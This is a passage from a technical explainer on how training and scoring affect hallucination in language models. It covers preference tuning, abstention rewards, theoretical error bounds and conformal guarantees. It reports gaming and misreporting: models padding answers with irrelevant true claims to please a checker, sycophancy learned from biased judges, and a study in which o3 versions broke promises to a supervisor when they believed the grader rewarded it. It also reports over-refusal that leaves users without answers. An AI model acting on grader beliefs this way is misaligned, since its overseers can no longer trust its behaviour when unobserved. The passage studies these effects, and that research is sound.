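| Tian: Llama-2 7B Chat, biographies | 19.0 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 4.1 |
| Tian: Llama-2 7B Chat, medical questions | 9.6 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Lin: Llama-2 7B, its own best biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Lin: Llama-2 7B, biographies written with retrieval | 13.5 | 23.7 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

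The first row shows a real gain, with more true claims and fewer false ones. In a similar test on the older Llama-1, people who counted errors by hand found that accuracy rose from 58 per cent before tuning to 85 per cent after. The automatic checker gave 67 and 92 per cent, so it overestimated accuracy but found a similar gain. The gain was much smaller for the Chat model, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences.

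Lin and colleagues found almost no reduction in false claims when the model learned from its own best biographies. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for their different results is that Tian and colleagues chose well-known people, about whom even a small model has stored a good deal. In the last row, the preferred biographies came from a version of the model with access to documents. They were more accurate than anything the model wrote alone, yet training on them raised the number of false claims by almost half, because the model learned to write detailed biographies without having stored the details.

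Ordinary preference tuning for helpfulness had a similar effect. In the larger Llama-2 70B, it raised correct claims per biography from 21.1 to 24.6 and false ones from 26.8 to 35.0. Adding factual pairs and a more careful first stage of training lowered false claims to 28.5 and raised correct ones to 25.9. This was clearly better than ordinary tuning, but the model still made more false claims than it did before any preference tuning.

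### Accuracy without relevance

Chen and colleagues compared training on fixed pairs of answers with reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to reason before answering. They paired answers of similar length, because more accurate answers tend to be shorter and the model might otherwise learn to be brief. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. For the last column, GPT-4o chose between each answer and one from the original model.

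| Training | Correct claims per answer | Share correct | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 45.0% | |
| Fixed pairs | 25.7 | 67.8% | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement, accuracy only | 30.0 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement, accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement, accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 68.1% | 54.4% |

The model in the fourth row scored best on both factual measures, but the judge rated it worst. It had learned to add true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for beating the original model's answer fixed most of this problem. The resulting model still made 10.8 unsupported claims per answer, down from 22.1. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results.

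### Reasoning models

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only a correct final answer, usually in maths or coding. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this increases hallucination. DeepSeek-R1 gave truthful answers to 45 per cent of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the large-scale reasoning training. But in the same table, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models generally hallucinate less when developers combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. The effect seems to depend on the whole training process.

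Li and Ng's mathematics is more useful for explaining why errors persist. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the model is right with probability *p*. In the simplest form of the method, a wrong answer produces no update and a right one produces an update of size *g*. The average update is *pg* and its standard deviation is *g*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the noise relative to the average is √((1 − *p*)/*p*). This ratio is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and about 10 at *p* = 0.01. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, *p* is 0 and there is no update, so this kind of training cannot directly correct the error.

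Their remedy also gives each sentence of the reasoning a score of 1 if Wikipedia passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise, so the model can learn something even from a wrong answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 38 to 58 per cent, and its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 36 to 76 per cent.

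Wang and colleagues had found that reasoning turned some of Qwen3's right answers wrong. In July 2026 they trained against this problem using *mixed-mode advantage regularisation*, in which the model answers each question six times with reasoning and twice without. Each answer scores about +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and training favours answers that score above the average of all eight.

Suppose both direct answers are right but only two of the six reasoned ones are. The average score of the reasoned answers is −0.33, so a wrong one scores 0.67 below average. Including the direct answers raises the average to 0, so a wrong one scores 1 below it. Training therefore discourages reasoning more strongly where the model would have done better without it.

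Across six sets of factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 27.6 to 29.6 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 22.8 to 25.5 per cent. Part of the gain may be noise, because the larger model gained about 44 correct answers on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified but only about 34 on the whole of SimpleQA, from which those questions come.

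The choice of training questions mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues used questions on which the model did much better in one mode than in the other. When they trained on randomly chosen questions instead, the 4-billion-parameter model's average barely changed.

### Choosing among stored facts

That last result fits the view that this training makes some of the answers a model can already give more likely than others. If the model gives the right founding year 2 per cent of the time, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of ten samples will include it, and training can then favour it. But no pair can contain the right year if the model never gives it.

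Tian and colleagues' results on held-out people support the same account. The model learned nothing about those people from the training pairs, so the extra true claims must have come from what it had already stored. Preference optimisation should therefore help most with semantic illusions and with facts that a model has stored but fails to recall, and help little with facts it never learned.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

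Developers could try to supply missing facts in the tuning data. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2. They called a fact unknown if the model got it wrong in all of 170 attempts, then trained the model to answer different mixtures of known and unknown questions. It learned the unknown answers much more slowly. As it did so, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly according to

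accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* and *U* are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned. With half of each, stopping when the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones gives about 40 per cent. Continuing until it has learned everything gives about 36.

In the extreme case, the model trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. Its accuracy on test facts it had previously known very well was then 56 per cent, compared with 96 per cent when training stopped early.

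Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that such training may cause errors because new facts disturb stored facts about similar things. Many researchers had suspected that it teaches a model to guess, because it rewards answers the model has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on small open models and saw accuracy on known facts fall by about 15 points. They then taught a model invented facts about places with either realistic names or random codes. After learning facts such as that "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. If the model had only learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

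Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during training reduced the drop in accuracy from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The drop is also smaller with ordinary tuning data, with accuracy on known facts ending 2.6 points below its starting level after tuning on 15,000 general instructions.

This experiment counts only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, so it can't show whether training also teaches the model to guess about things it never knew. Both this experiment and Gekhman and colleagues' study used supervised training, in which the model imitates given answers, but Lin and colleagues' result with retrieved biographies suggests that preference pairs can do similar harm.

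### Precision bought by saying less

A developer can remove facts unfamiliar to the model from the tuning data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 training answers into claims, asked the untuned model five questions about each claim and deleted the claims it could not recall consistently. About four fifths of the claims remained. They then tuned Qwen3 4B on either the original or the edited answers and asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

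| | Original answers | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Correct claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| False claims (calculated) | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share correct | 36% | 56% |
| Score with refusals counted as fully correct | 34% | 76% |

Editing removed almost four fifths of the false claims and half of the true ones. Much of the increase from 34 to 76 comes from refusals. Nearly all of these concerned people about whom the other model had hallucinated, so they were mostly appropriate, and this could be a worthwhile trade-off for many users. But the model did not gain knowledge. It may also have learned to refuse partly by imitation, because the editing step could replace an answer with a refusal when too little of the answer remained.

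### What the checker misses

An automatic reward covers only what the checker can verify. If the checker uses Wikipedia as its reference, the reward gives the model an incentive to drop true claims that Wikipedia lacks and to repeat Wikipedia's errors.

Training can also make the checker less reliable. Suppose an answer contains on average 10 false claims, of which the checker catches 9. Training removes 8 of those 9 but leaves the 1 that the checker missed. The measured number of errors falls from 9 to 1, a reduction of 89 per cent, while the true number falls from 10 to 2, or 80 per cent. The checker now catches only half of the false claims. A tester who corrected the result with the old catch rate of 90 per cent would estimate 1.1 remaining errors instead of 2. Testers must therefore measure the catch rate again on answers from the tuned model.

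### Judges that like confidence and agreement

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* that when people or general-purpose models choose the preferred answers for training, they can reward fluency and confidence over truth. The researchers swapped the labels when the preferred answer was less factual than the rejected one, gave extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality, and added synthetic false answers. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42 to 8 per cent.

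*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, can arise in the same way. A small bias in the judges is enough, as the mathematics of preference optimisation shows:

1. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and judges prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 60 per cent of the time.
2. The loss assumes that the probability of preferring one answer is *σ* of the difference in rewards. A preference of 60 to 40 implies a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.
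3. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.41/*β*). With *β* at 0.1, that is about 58.
4. A model that agreed with mistaken users 10 per cent of the time would then agree 87 per cent of the time.

Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, and with *β* at 0.5 the figure would be only 20 per cent. Still, a fact-checker should decide the preferred answer whenever the prompt contains a claim that it can check. To measure the effect, a tester can ask each question neutrally and again with a user's wrong opinion attached, both before and after tuning. If tuning cuts errors on the neutral version from 20 to 12 but raises them on the version with the opinion from 25 to 35, an average over both would hide the increase.

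### Fewer refusals of unanswerable questions

Rewards for correct final answers encourage guessing, just as accuracy scores do, and can make a model less willing to decline to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using maths problems with a necessary detail removed. One problem gives the average of a set of consecutive numbers after someone erased one of them, but omits that the set starts at 1. A trained model assumed that the set had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

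After ordinary reinforcement learning on maths, four small models declined at most 8 per cent of unanswerable word problems, even though they had been trained with prompts that allowed the reply "I don't know". Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding the models for declining them, raised this to 79 to 85 per cent in three of the models. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, reached 4 per cent. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, but by 1 or 2 points on a larger set of Olympiad problems.

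The habit of declining carried over to factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens live, and one model declined 99 per cent of them. But all the answerable questions in the study were maths problems, so the results don't rule out that the model also began to decline factual questions it could answer.

### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. Such a model is hard to tell from an honest one, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For a second copy, they reversed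 the two preferences. Both copies then worked on a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the difference between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

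This experiment concerned promises and code, so the 78 points are not a rate of factual error. In factual training, a model may learn what its fact-checker accepts and become less accurate when nothing suggests its answers will be checked. A developer could test for this by giving one copy of the model documents about a grader that rewards confident detail, and another copy documents about a grader that rewards admitting gaps in knowledge. If the two copies then make very different numbers of false claims on the same questions, the model's accuracy depends on what it has learned about how answers are scored.

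### Separating real gains from side effects

A test of factual tuning needs questions on facts and topics that are absent from the tuning data, because a model can memorise the answers it was trained on. It also needs a checker that was not used in training, preferably with people checking at least a sample. Chen and colleagues' final test used a different implementation and different models from the training reward, but it followed the same method and so could miss the same errors. The tester should report both the number of correct claims and the share of claims that are correct.

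Suppose a health charity tunes three versions of its assistant and tests them on 100 questions about conditions that were not in the tuning data.

| | Before | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct, training checker | 72% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Share correct, independent checker | 70% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Correct claims | 1,400 | 1,500 | 700 | 1,400 |
| False claims | 600 | 170 | 80 | 400 |

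The training checker cannot distinguish the three versions. Version A has improved. Version B makes the fewest false claims, but mainly because it makes fewer claims overall, and it has lost half of its correct claims. Version C makes a third fewer false claims, but much of its apparent gain comes from errors that the training checker misses.

The charity should instruct the original assistant to give only the facts it is surest of, then compare its answers with version B's. If the original also gives about 700 correct and 80 false claims, the tuning has achieved no more than the instruction did.

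Many of version A's 1,500 true claims could be irrelevant to the question. To check this, people who do not know which version wrote each answer can mark the claims that help to answer it. If 1,200 of the original 1,400 true claims were relevant but only 1,000 of version A's 1,500 are, version A has become more accurate but less useful. Its 170 remaining false claims can then go through the passage test for stored facts. Better preference pairs might still correct the false claims where the model has stored the right fact, but further tuning of this kind will not supply facts it has not stored.

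## Letting the model decline to answer

If a model has never stored a stranger's birthday, it can only guess or decline to answer, and better tuning will not supply the date. A random guess is right about once in 365 tries, so a model that guessed on 1,000 such questions would get about 997 wrong. Search would find some of the dates, but others appear on no web page. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some real questions are unanswerable, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

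### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimated how often a model straight from pretraining can be expected to state falsehoods. Their result concerns *arbitrary* facts, which no rule can predict, such as what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday or the publication year of *The Shining*, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). By contrast, the fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is *systematic*, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

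The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that half of the lunch posts in the training text report a fact that appears nowhere else in it. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about half of all future true posts will then report facts that the model has not seen.
2. A calibrated model writes unseen statements about as often as they occur in real text, so about half of its own lunch posts will be new.
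3. The model cannot tell which new statements are true, and far more possible lunches are false than true. Nearly all of its new posts, and so about half of all its lunch posts, will be false.

Calibration here concerns the model's probabilities for whole statements, not the confidence it expresses in words. In symbols, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*R* − 7/√*n*,

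where *M* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, *C* is the model's miscalibration, *R* is the number of true facts divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents. For lunches *R* is tiny. For birthdays it is 1/364, which makes the third term 0.82, so this version of the bound is almost useless for them.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between these quantities. They found that its general direction held, but its size varied so much with the model and the data that they advise against using the formula to predict exact rates.

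### From judging statements to writing them

The later work by Kalai and colleagues gives a stronger bound that also covers questions, birthdays and the reply "I don't know". It rests on a link between writing an answer and judging whether one is valid:

1. Build a test set in which half the items are valid answers from the training text and half are errors picked at random.
2. Use the model to sort them. An item counts as valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors.
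3. Count the items that the model misjudges. An error that passes as valid is one that the model would write fairly often. A valid item that fails has too little probability, and the model must have given the rest to something else.

If *V* is the number of valid answers, this leads to

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of items misjudged) − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ* (delta), is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares how often the model writes items above the cut-off with how often such items occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps *δ* small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities of those items would improve the model's predictions.

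A model misclassifies few spellings, so the bound for spelling is low. For birthdays absent from its training data, it may misclassify up to half of the items, which puts the bound near 100 per cent.

For arbitrary facts, the newest version of the proof, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

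again with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question. With *s* at 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the floor for birthdays is about 8 per cent if there are a million training examples and 18 per cent if there are 100 million. The rule of thumb that 20 per cent of facts seen once means at least 20 per cent errors therefore holds only for very large training sets. The researchers also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to *s*, so nobody can prove a much higher floor under the same conditions.

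### What the bound leaves out

The proof assumes that the training data has no errors, that users' questions resemble those in training, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real conditions are worse, so these assumptions make the lower bound on errors smaller. The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model's miscalibration, *δ*, is large. Post-training can also reduce errors while making a model less calibrated, though to a lesser degree. GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, which also reduced its hallucinations.

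The bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times, such as capital cities, or on systematic facts, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in several places, such as the author's web page, so the statistics do not make invented references inevitable. Models invented them anyway, probably because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Invented references therefore needed a different remedy, and the search tools that Tay tested have nearly eliminated them.

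### The separate claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion by a different route. They treat a language model as a computer program that gives one output for each input, and count any output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. Their proof uses a *diagonal argument*:

1. List the models as number 0, number 1 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model. List all possible questions in the same way.
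2. Define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is now wrong at least once.
3. To make the errors infinite in number, define the correct answer to each question as something that differs from the answers of all models up to that number. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later one.

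The same argument applies to any single model, and to a panel of models or a model that checks its own work, because each of these is still one computer program.

Xu and colleagues prove that every model fails to reproduce some possible set of correct answers. Their argument that hallucination is therefore inevitable in the real world is much weaker. In the proof, they choose the correct answers to contradict the models, but birthdays and drug doses do not depend on what any model writes. They also accept that the theorem does not apply to a system with outside knowledge, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to inevitability, a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

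The paper by Xu and colleagues is more useful on tasks that take too long to compute. For example, no existing model could list every 50-letter string of a's and b's, because there are more than 10¹⁵ of them, but a model could still decline the request.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question from 20 onwards fails on infinitely many, but users see a failure only about once in a million questions.

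They then prove that, with enough training data, some training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. The proof assumes that the training answers are correct and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions. The method it uses memorises every training question and answer, and returns an empty reply to any other question.

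This answers the diagonal argument but is not a practical way to build a product. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, the formula requires more than 10³⁰ training examples. Suzuki and colleagues say that real language has patterns that should reduce this number, but they deliberately assume none. Their result is also compatible with Kalai and Vempala's, because almost no common question would appear only once in a training set that large. In the data developers actually have, many facts appear once or never, so a model needs a way to decline questions about them.

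### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

On a test scored by accuracy, guessing an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so their choices can favour guessing even if nobody intends this.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests behind popular leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks). Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

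Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which does not measure hallucination. A model that always gave wrong answers with 0 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignored the confidence figure would still read a wrong answer every time.

### Scoring with a threshold

The classic remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. The tester chooses a threshold *t* between 0 and 1 and awards

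- 1 point for a right answer,
- 0 points for abstaining,
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 90 per cent it would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 and should answer. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

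Several human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and told candidates so. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models by stating the penalty in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. One model can then do well under every penalty by changing how often it abstains. Otherwise, which model scores best depends on the penalty, as it does on AA-Omniscience.

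### Error against coverage

A system that gives each answer a confidence score can withhold answers that score below a chosen threshold. Plotting its error rate against its coverage at each threshold gives an *error-coverage curve*. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 250 wrong. The table shows the results of withholding its answers below different thresholds. The last three columns give the total score with a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer.

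| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 750 | 250 | 25% | 500 | 0 | −1,500 |
| 40% | 85% | 723 | 127 | 15% | 596 | 342 | −420 |
| 60% | 75% | 673 | 77 | 10% | 596 | 442 | −20 |
| 80% | 60% | 568 | 32 | 5% | 536 | 472 | 280 |
| 95% | 40% | 392 | 8 | 2% | 384 | 368 | 320 |

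Moving from answering everything to a cut-off of 40 per cent removes 123 wrong answers and only 27 right ones. The last increase in the cut-off removes 24 wrong answers and 176 right ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about seven times the credit for a right one. The best cut-off therefore rises from 40 or 60 per cent to 95 per cent as the penalty rises from 1 to 9.

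Eight errors remain even at the strictest setting. If their confidence scores are no lower than those of the 392 right answers, no cut-off will separate the errors from the right answers.

### Results with two answers instead of one

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of abstention on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores, so each figure could be off by about one.

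| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check improved the net score for all four models, although it lowered their accuracy. For each right answer lost, it removed about two wrong answers with Gemini and more with the other three models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

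Part of the fall in errors comes from answering fewer questions. If Gemini had skipped questions at random until it reached the same coverage, it would still have given about 20 wrong answers, so the check picked out errors well. Opus would have given about 24, so more than half of its improvement came from lower coverage alone.

### Telling the model the threshold

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt requires no training. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that abstaining would earn half a point, the models' net scores rose by 3 to 20 points per 100 questions, even without the consistency check. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that never answers. At the 0.75 threshold, where answering is worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence, fewer than 75 per cent of their answers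 were right.

The same method can show whether a model is declining questions it could answer correctly. With no rule stated in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the other 63.2 per cent. When the prompt told it to guess, it got 21.8 per cent right and 76.7 per cent wrong, and declined only 1.5 per cent. It answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 of them right, so declining them was the better choice unless a wrong answer did almost no harm.

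*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which models' abstention rates barely changed with the stated penalty but depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In one, an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" made the small model Llama-3-8B answer far fewer questions. In another, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

A firm may do better to ask the model for an answer and a confidence figure, then use ordinary code to withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. In one of the reviewed studies, this raised the score compared with letting the model decide whether to answer. The confidence figure still has to help separate right answers from wrong ones, which the firm can check by drawing the error-coverage curve on its own questions.

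### Rewards for declining

Developers can also train a model to abstain by rewarding it for doing so. *TruthRL*, a method that several later studies build on, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested various rewards for abstaining on the multiple-choice medical questions in MedMCQA. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent of questions, while it declined 41.0 per cent and answered 48.7 per cent correctly. Skipping 41 per cent of the questions at random would have left at least 19 per cent wrong, so the model had learned something about which questions to skip.

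The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, decline every question. On open-ended questions, the training failed because the models initially answered "I don't know" so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward.

Such rewards are hard to tune. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) trained separate models with TruthRL, keeping the score for a wrong answer at −1 and varying the reward for abstaining. When abstaining also scored −1, the models answered almost everything. At −0.9, coverage (the share of questions answered) dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference.

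*KARL* (2026) offers a likely explanation. This kind of training compares several replies to the same question and divides each reply's distance from the average score by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose seven replies are wrong, scoring −1 each, and one is an abstention. If abstaining scores 0, the average is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the abstention is 2.65 standard deviations above the average. If abstaining scores −0.9, the distance and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, so the result is still 2.65 and training favours abstention just as strongly. If the model ends up always declining, all its replies score the same and it stops learning. *KARL* tries to avoid this by first training the model to find out what it can answer, and then training it to abstain.

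*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use search, sets the reward for declining separately for each question. If the model's estimated chance of success is 80 per cent, declining earns 0.2, so answering earns more on average. If the chance is 10 per cent, declining earns 0.9. The method also penalises the model for declining more often than these estimates justify.

A fixed penalty also builds one threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a developer who needs a different threshold must usually retrain the model. Putting the threshold in the training prompts could avoid this, but in earlier work reviewed by *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models trained this way responded to it weakly or not at all.

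Another approach rewards accurate confidence instead of abstention. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and loses (1 − *q*)² points if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting the answer's actual probability of being right. Each user can then choose how much confidence to require before accepting an answer. The reward must also include points for right answers, because otherwise a model could avoid any loss by giving nonsense with zero confidence.

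### Signals from inside the model

Confidence can also come from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading the question and writing the answer. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that the tester trains separately:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and save its internal numbers at a fixed point, such as the last word of the question.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
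3. Train the probe to predict the mark by giving each number a weight and adding up the results.
4. On new questions, withhold the answer if the probe's estimate is below the threshold.

A probe that uses only the question as input can stop a bad answer before the model writes it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related signal, the variation in the model's internal numbers when it answers the same question several times, which needs no trained probe.

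The probe learns whatever distinguishes right from wrong answers in its training set. If most of the wrong answers concern obscure people, it may learn to recognise obscure people and miss errors about famous ones. Testers should therefore check it on subjects absent from its training set. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* also distinguishes doubt about an answer from doubt about whether the question has one, so a probe for the first may not detect the second.

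### Guarantees from a calibration set

Whatever the source of the confidence score, the operator must still choose a cut-off. *Conformal* methods choose it so that the error rate stays below a limit with a mathematical guarantee. One version, which *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) summarises, lets the system fall back on a vaguer claim. If it is not sure enough that somebody was born on 14 October 1971, it can say "in autumn 1971" or "in the 1970s". For a limit of 10 per cent, the procedure could run as follows:

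1. Collect 99 questions of the kind that users ask, with known answers.
2. For each one, find the lowest cut-off from which the system makes no false claim.
3. Sort these 99 values and use the 90th smallest as the cut-off for new questions.

If the new question is of the same kind as the 99, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the last ten, where the cut-off would be too low, is therefore at most 10 per cent.

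The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the new question could have swapped places with any of the 99 without changing the statistics. It fails if users start asking about a law that changed last week. The guarantee also applies to the average over all questions, not to each one, so a system could be wrong on 2 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones and still meet the limit. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* points out that the guarantee also holds only relative to the reference judgements, so it doesn't account for any false claims that the people or software marking the 99 answers missed.

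The average may also include questions that the system declined. If it answers 40 questions out of 100 and 10 of the answers are wrong, it meets a 10 per cent limit even though a quarter of its answers are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore controls the error rate among the answers given. Its method computes a cautious upper estimate of that rate for each cut-off, then picks the cut-off that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping the estimate within the limit. If 12 of 400 answers in the calibration set are wrong, the observed rate is 3 per cent. The upper estimate at 95 per cent confidence is just under 5 per cent, so the operator can promise a 5 per cent limit but not a 3 per cent one.

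No such method can make up for a poor confidence score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum amount of abstention and describes cases where certification is impossible. An example shows why such limits exist. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions wrong and the limit is 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. If its confidence score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, it must decline 25 questions. If the score carries no information, it must decline about 83. If the limit is instead 5 per cent of the answers given, a model with an uninformative score can never meet it, because 30 per cent of its answers will be wrong however few it gives.

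### Refusals that leave the user with nothing

Reporting coverage reveals when a system avoids errors by declining to answer, but it does not help users. A lawyer whose AI assistant declines half of all questions still has to research those questions, and may go back to a tool that always answers.

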